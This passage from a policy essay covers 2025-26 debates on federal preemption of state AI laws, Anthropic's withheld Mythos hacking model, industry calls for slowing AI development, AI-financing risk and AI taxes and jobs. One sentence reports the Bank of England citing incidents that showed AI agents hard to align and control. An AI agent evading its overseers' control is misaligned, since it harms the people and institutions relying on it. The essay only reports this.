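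The security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, published a version of Lee's case that relied more on Congress's record. *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025) argued that Congress had shown it could not pass meaningful consumer protections, so it made no sense to stop the states, which could. This argument is about timing, and it would be much weaker if Congress passed a serious law. Seventeen Republican governors had also opposed the summer ban.

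States could regulate how people use AI while the federal government regulates its development. The Center for Data Innovation's *Why Objections to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws Are Wrong* (2025) compares this with cycling, where states require helmets but don't regulate the design of bicycles. States could still decide how schools and police use AI. The Center concedes that federal standards might be weaker than a state's, but thinks only Congress can weigh those standards against national security and competition with China.

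The comparison overlooks that states can ignore bicycle design because the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission sets safety standards for it. No federal law set such standards for frontier models. If Congress had adopted this division in 2025 without writing them, states could have kept regulating CV-sorting software, but SB 53's rules on catastrophic risk would have lost their force with no federal rules to replace them.

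A narrower law could override only state rules on frontier models, and only once federal duties applied to the same companies. This suits the problem well because few companies build such models, each trains a model once for the whole country, and a disaster would not stop at a state border. The federal law would override California's but leave state laws on deepfakes, hiring and children's chatbots in place. The board would get one set of rules for the most expensive part of the industry. Lee could accept the plan only if the federal duties were real, because otherwise it would give the companies what the columns warned about.

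In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, argues that Congress should set minimum rules on existential safety, national security and harms that cross borders, and let states go further. He thinks independent legislatures working in parallel will think of protections that a single regulator would miss. A more recent federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would preempt state laws for three years instead of ten, and Weinberg considers even that unjustified.

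The board and Lee would have to disagree on whether federal law should set a minimum or a maximum. A minimum would let states add requirements, so companies would still not have a single rule book. A maximum would give them one, but a state that thought it too weak couldn't add stricter rules. The White House framework's promise of uniformity doesn't remove this choice. Neither does the slogan "no federal AI preemption without a corresponding national framework", which the Foundation for American Innovation called a consensus. The foundation noted that the slogan left open what the framework would contain.

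### Safety rules and calls for a slowdown

By spring 2026 both the board and Lee were writing about a more dangerous technology. In *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026), the board described Anthropic's Mythos model as "a world-class hacker". Anthropic kept the model from the public, published a detailed account of it and briefed the government. Through an initiative called Project Glasswing, it also worked with other firms to fix the flaws the model had found, which Anthropic said numbered in the thousands. The board praised this as a "public-spirited process".

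The praise shows that the board took the danger of cyberattacks seriously, though its concern was damage to software, not extinction. But voluntary caution isn't enough, because a competitor with a similar model and less money might not hold it back as Anthropic did with Mythos. To address this risk, a rule book would have to require at least some of what Anthropic did by choice.

Washington began to move that way. In May, Olson (2026) argued in *‘Dangerous’ Mythos Is Showcasing London’s AI Skills* that Britain was better placed than the United States to oversee AI, but also reported that Microsoft, Alphabet and xAI had agreed to give American officials early access to new models for security testing. That agreement made Lee's "business as usual" verdict look dated within weeks, although no law required the companies to keep to it.

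Over the summer, people inside the industry began asking for outside restraint. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition urging Washington to support an international framework that could slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The dilemma is that a company that slows down alone falls behind. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower growth in the capabilities of frontier models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry, reported that Amodei promised outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, permanently, and the right to publish their findings. Amodei also asked democracies to coordinate and wanted antitrust protection for companies that agreed to slow down together. Rival companies agreed with his call,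 which Trump described as a hoax.

Lee sided with the companies against the president. In a column of 15 September, quoted on Lee's website, Lee criticized "a commander in chief unwilling to acknowledge the pivotal moment that faces us". Lee thought Trump's attitude had probably ruined the chance of progress at a coming summit with Xi Jinping, although, according to the headline, a US-China pact was possible.

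This is slightly at odds with Lee's warning ten months earlier about "a few tech power players", some of whom were now asking for the slowdown. A treaty would be consistent with that warning, because public officials would control the pace. The antitrust exemption is harder to reconcile with it, because it would let a handful of companies set the pace among themselves. The column also suggests that Lee defended the states only up to a point. On the largest risks Lee too looked to the federal government, because California cannot negotiate with China.

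It is less clear how large Lee thought those risks were. The phrase "harms of artificial intelligence" in the column could mean anything from fraud to extinction, and the word "pivotal" doesn't indicate how likely a catastrophe is. In a second column that day, about chipmakers' shares, Lee expected AI companies to need all their planned data centres and more even if development paused, so Lee evidently did not think a slowdown would end the industry.

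Lee's columns on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for their users, were about competition. Lee used Meta's agent, Muse, to organise a calendar and shop on Amazon. Amazon objected to the agent, and Lee warned that consumers would lose out if large companies blocked each other's agents. Lee added that companies that refused to cooperate risked "being forced to open up". As in the columns on preemption, the danger was that a few companies would use their position to decide what everyone else may do.

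A pact would also need willing partners in China. According to Newsday's summary, Thorbecke (2026) argued in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China's AI industry was finding it harder to treat safety as a side issue. If so, Lee's pact has better prospects than Trump's dismissal suggested, though companies that care more about safety may still be unwilling to slow down.

After the November elections, Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) saw an appetite among the new members for heavy regulation. The president, who preferred light regulation, could still veto any bill. Amodei has proposed a legal "speed limit" on AI systems that build their successors, and Parekh summed up the approach to federal law as "a federal floor, not a ceiling". Companies that wanted Congress to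 override state laws in 2025 may therefore face stricter federal rules as well as state ones. If Congress and the president cannot agree, the states will keep writing the rules, as Lee wanted in March.

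## 2026: the board on jobs, taxes and financial risk

The board called for one federal rule book but left open what the rules should say. It was more specific about the economy. In two editorials in early 2026, it considered how a failed AI boom could spread losses through the financial system and how a successful one could put millions of people out of work.

### If the boom fails

In an editorial of 12 February 2026, *AI can be transformational and still be a bubble*, the board expected "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest data centres, to invest more than $3 trillion through 2030. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle together made up about a quarter of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies worth nearly $60 trillion in total. The board asked who would bear the losses if AI stocks were a bubble, a possibility Ferguson had raised in 2024.

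Those losses could be large even if the technology worked. The board thought, based on the history of cars and broadband, that most of today's big players would not earn the returns they hoped for. If investors valued Nvidia's profits at the average rate for the index, the company would lose about $1.5 trillion in market value even if its profits stayed the same.

Whether a crisis followed would depend on who held the risk and how much they had borrowed. The dot-com crash of the early 2000s spread losses among shareholders, who cut their spending, and the recession was mild. In the subprime mortgage crisis, financial institutions held investments that a small rise in defaults could ruin. Borrowing magnifies losses. If $100 of shares falls by a fifth, an investor who bought them with savings still has $80, but one who put in $20 and borrowed the rest has nothing, and the lender bears any further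 loss. Archegos, a heavily indebted investment firm, cost its lenders more than $10 billion this way in 2021.

The board thought some AI borrowing looked safe. Meta's $30 billion deal for a data centre in Louisiana involved the largest single corporate bond ever issued and kept the debt off Meta's balance sheet. But Meta effectively guaranteed the payments, and most of the bond's holders were mutual funds and exchange-traded funds.

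Other loans were harder to trace. Insurers were lending to hyperscalers privately, and some of those insurers increasingly relied on short-term funding, which can dry up long before a data centre pays for itself. Private-credit firms, which lend outside the banking system, had provided an estimated $200 billion, some of it probably borrowed from banks. Software companies owed hundreds of billions more, and their lenders could lose money even if the boom went well, because AI might take those companies' business.

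The board wanted the Financial Stability Oversight Council, where American regulators monitor risks to the financial system, to find out where borrowing was concentrated. It also wanted regulators to insist on ample equity capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before creditors do. Regulators had instead relaxed equity requirements, lifted curbs on lending to indebted companies and paid less attention to systemic risk. The board did not name a capital ratio or propose any limit on AI investment.

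Nine months later the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that stress in one market was more likely to reach others. Financing is circular when, for example, a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), a Dow Jones news report, gives the Bank's estimates that hyperscalers would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025, and that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceeded $4 trillion.

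The Bank shared the board's worry about hidden exposures but saw more ways for trouble to spread. Investors with losses on shares might sell government bonds to repay their loans. The demand for capital might also be raising interest rates worldwide; if so, the boom was already costing households and governments money. The Bank also linked financial stability to the control of AI itself, because recent incidents had shown how hard AI agents were to align and control. On that subject, the board had mentioned only "AI-driven trading gone awry", in a list of other dangers.

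One week in November partly tested the board's view that shareholders can absorb large losses if they are widely dispersed. Companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in market value, well over twice the fall the board had imagined for Nvidia, before prices partly recovered. The Bank found that little of the damage spread to other markets, which fits the board's view. But the week did not test whether the borrowers behind $200 billion of private loans can repay them.

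The board favoured more equity for banks, while the Bank of England moved to reduce capital requirements. The Standard's *Bank of England sees greater financial risks from AI and lending* reports that the Bank's December 2025 warning about AI came with the first cut in British banks' capital requirements since 2008. Radar Digital's *BoE warns about AI debt and proposes reducing capital requirements* (2026) reports that the November warning came with further reductions, which could let banks lend £175 billion more. The Bank considered British banks well capitalised. The board argued that equity helps in any scenario, including one where regulators have misjudged who is exposed.

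### If the boom succeeds

Several Americans proposed taxing AI to protect workers or share the gains. According to *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the investor Mark Cuban and the Michigan politician Mallory McMorrow wanted to tax each token, the fragment of text that a model produces. Amodei suggested a tax of about 3% on the revenue from models.

In April Bloomberg Opinion accepted that AI could radically change millions of jobs, perhaps most jobs, and eliminate many. It still opposed taxes meant to slow this down, mainly because of productivity. Living standards can keep rising only if each hour of work produces more, and AI could achieve that because it can do so much of the work, which is also why it threatens jobs. The board thought slowing AI made no more sense than delaying electrification would have in the 1880s. The United States would also decline relative to its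 competitors if other countries went ahead.

The comparison with electrification is better evidence about the long run than about the transition. The board itself expected AI to spread extraordinarily fast and cause abrupt shifts in the demand for labour. A tax that spread the same layoffs over ten years instead of three would delay the gains but not eliminate them. The board did not try to show, as it would need to, that the delay would do more harm than the disruption it prevented.

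Productivity gains also do not reach workers automatically. In *Will AI take all of our jobs?* (2026), the economist Dean Baker notes that American productivity grew by about 3% a year from 1947 to 1973, enough to more than double output per hour. Wages rose quickly and there was no mass unemployment, which supports the board's view. But Baker credits the institutions and laws of the time for spreading the gains, and he doubts that AI will bring a comparable boom.

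Some supporters of a tax want only to discourage AI that replaces workers, while sparing AI that assists them. The board called this distinction valid in theory but almost impossible to apply, because most jobs are "bundles of tasks". A patent examiner, for example, searches earlier documents, compares them with the application, judges whether the invention is new and writes a decision. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, describe an AI tool at the US patent office that cuts search times from hours to seconds.

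Suppose an examiner works 40 hours a week and spends 16 of them searching, and the tool cuts those 16 hours to four. The same work now takes 28 hours. If the number of applications stays the same, the office can handle them with 30% fewer examiners. If it has a backlog, it can keep everyone and decide about 40% more cases. Or examiners can spend the 12 hours saved on closer comparisons than they used to have time for, which makes their expertise more valuable. The office buys the same software in each case, so it would pay the same tax on the software whether or not it cut jobs.

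AI's effect on employment depends partly on how much more of the work people want. In *The AI jobs crisis no one is talking about*, Olson quoted Amodei as saying that if AI does 90% of a job, "then everyone does the 10% of the job". Everyone would then stay fully employed only if customers wanted ten times as much of the work. Amodei had earlier warned that AI would eliminate more than half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Olson expected neither outcome and thought the remaining jobs would quietly get worse.

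### The case for a tax

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) makes the strongest case against the board because it argues that too much automation hurts employers as well as workers. Workers are also customers, and a firm that replaces them keeps all the savings but shares the lost sales with its competitors.

In the economists' illustrative example, a worker costs $100 and software does the same task for $30, so the firm saves $70 by automating. The worker recovers $30 of the lost pay through a new job or benefits and would have spent half of the remaining $70 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 in sales. If seven firms share the market equally, the firm that automated loses $5 and its rivals together lose $30. In the model, each further task is harder to automate than the last. With the costs in this example, firms automate 65% of tasks, although all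 of them would earn more at 35%.

Foresight doesn't help, because a firm that holds back still loses sales when its rivals lay people off. A tax on profits doesn't help either, since it takes the same share of profit however much the firm automates. A universal basic income supports spending but doesn't change what a firm gains from automating each task. A tax of $30 per automated task would make the firm bear the whole $35 loss and reduce automation to the level that is best for the firms as a group. In this model, unrestrained automation leaves everyone worse off, including the owners, whereas the board ended its editorial by warning that "everybody loses" if innovation is held back.

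The result depends heavily on what happens to displaced workers. If they recover all their lost income, the case for the tax disappears. If they move into better-paid work, firms automate too little and the government should subsidise automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think a tax is needed because workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. The board is optimistic because of what electrification did for the whole economy over generations. Both can be correct, since later generations may be much richer even if some displaced workers never recover.

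The economists also assume that each automated task displaces one worker, so their model excludes cases like the patent office keeping its examiners and doing more work. In the basic model, AI lowers costs without raising output. When they assume that AI produces more than a worker, over-automation gets worse because firms also compete for market share. But they do not claim that better AI makes society poorer overall, and they acknowledge that lower prices would bring consumers the benefits that the board's case depends on.

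Collecting the tax would be difficult too. Officials would have to measure how much each firm had automated, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think payroll records and audits of what firms buy would give an approximate figure. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* discusses an objection from Palmer Luckey, founder of the defence company Anduril, that a domestic AI tax would make untaxed foreign models more attractive and require surveillance to enforce. In its simulation, a tax on robots is hard to avoid because robots are physical, but money paid for AI can leave the country as a licence fee. Taxing the American customer instead of the developer would cover foreign models as well, though American exporters would still face untaxed competitors.

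The board called the idea of steering electrification through taxes "absurd" except in theory. South Korea offers a modest counterexample. Its so-called robot tax concerned a tax credit for investment in automation, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the research, cites work suggesting that the policy may have been a cost-effective way to create jobs. The Korean experience is less relevant to a tax on chatbots, because governments can count robots more easily than tasks done by software.

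### Steering without a new tax

Acemoglu and his co-authors concede much of the board's point about classification. They sort technologies into five types and say that only those that create new tasks are sure to benefit workers, but that most real products combine several types. They compare an AI assistant that coaches cleaners with the app Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss delivery drivers, and guess that the underlying technology is nearly the same. In *wtf is pro worker ai*, the economist Gans wrote that reading their paper left him unsure that anyone knew what pro-worker AI was.

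Still, they disagree with the board about whether the market gets the balance right. Managers may automate well-paid work to weaken employees' bargaining power, even when this lowers productivity, as long as shareholders end up with more. If this is common, more automation does not always bring the higher output the board expects.

Much of what they propose also doesn't require officials to sort AI products into good and bad kinds. Government insurance programmes paid $2.1 trillion of the $4.9 trillion that Americans spent on health care in 2023, so officials could simply buy tools that let nurses do more. Acemoglu and colleagues would also tax hiring and training at the same rate as equipment and software. The board's proposal to shift taxes from wages to consumption would work in the same direction, because a wage tax makes people more expensive relative to machines, while a consumption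 tax is the same whichever of them made the product.

### What the board and Crook wanted instead

The board's other remedies would help workers adjust:

- States and the federal government should loosen occupational licensing, so that nurse practitioners, for example, can use AI to do work once reserved for doctors.
- Unemployment insurance should stop discouraging employers from hiring people they may not keep, and displaced workers or those forced to move should have a better safety net.
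- The tax code should reward workers and employers more generously for retraining.
- Congress should expand the earned income tax credit, which supplements low wages.

Acemoglu and colleagues also use the example of nurse practitioners and want looser licensing. American employers generally pay higher unemployment insurance contributions after layoffs. The proposal to reduce that penalty would make it cheaper to hire people, but also to replace them with software. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas want to make replacement more expensive. In their model, retraining narrows the gap between what firms do and what would be best for all of them, but closes it only if displaced workers recover their full income.

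These measures also offer less to people who never got a first job. Jacobin's *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026) reports that Stanford economists found that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the fields most exposed to AI fell 16% in just over a year. The figure alone doesn't prove that AI caused the fall. But if employers are hiring fewer beginners, many of those affected won't qualify for unemployment insurance, which normally requires previous work.

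In a signed column, Crook agreed with the board that automation raises productivity, that taxing it could easily backfire, and that workers need training, mobility and fewer licensing barriers. The board considered efforts to direct the AI revolution impractical, but Crook was more hopeful about influencing the technology's direction. Crook cited research by Autor and others on new kinds of work, which pay a premium at first and go disproportionately to younger, well-educated people, and wanted policy to encourage such work, partly through more public spending on basic research.

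Crook also conceded that the American tax system favours automation because it taxes labour more heavily than capital, a point the editorial did not mention. Economists usually defend light taxes on capital because investment promotes growth, but Crook wrote that this reasoning no longer holds if the investment goes mainly into displacing workers. Crook could accept this argument for removing an existing bias and still oppose a special tax on AI.

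Crook's programme depends on skilled people with AI outperforming AI alone. He expected this to remain true because artificial general intelligence was "still far off". The forecasters Ferguson cited in 2024 had expected a weak version of it by 2026. If machines can learn new tasks as fast as people, retraining will protect fewer workers. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) calculate that a government should start taxing AI when people in cognitive jobs begin to consider switching to manual ones.
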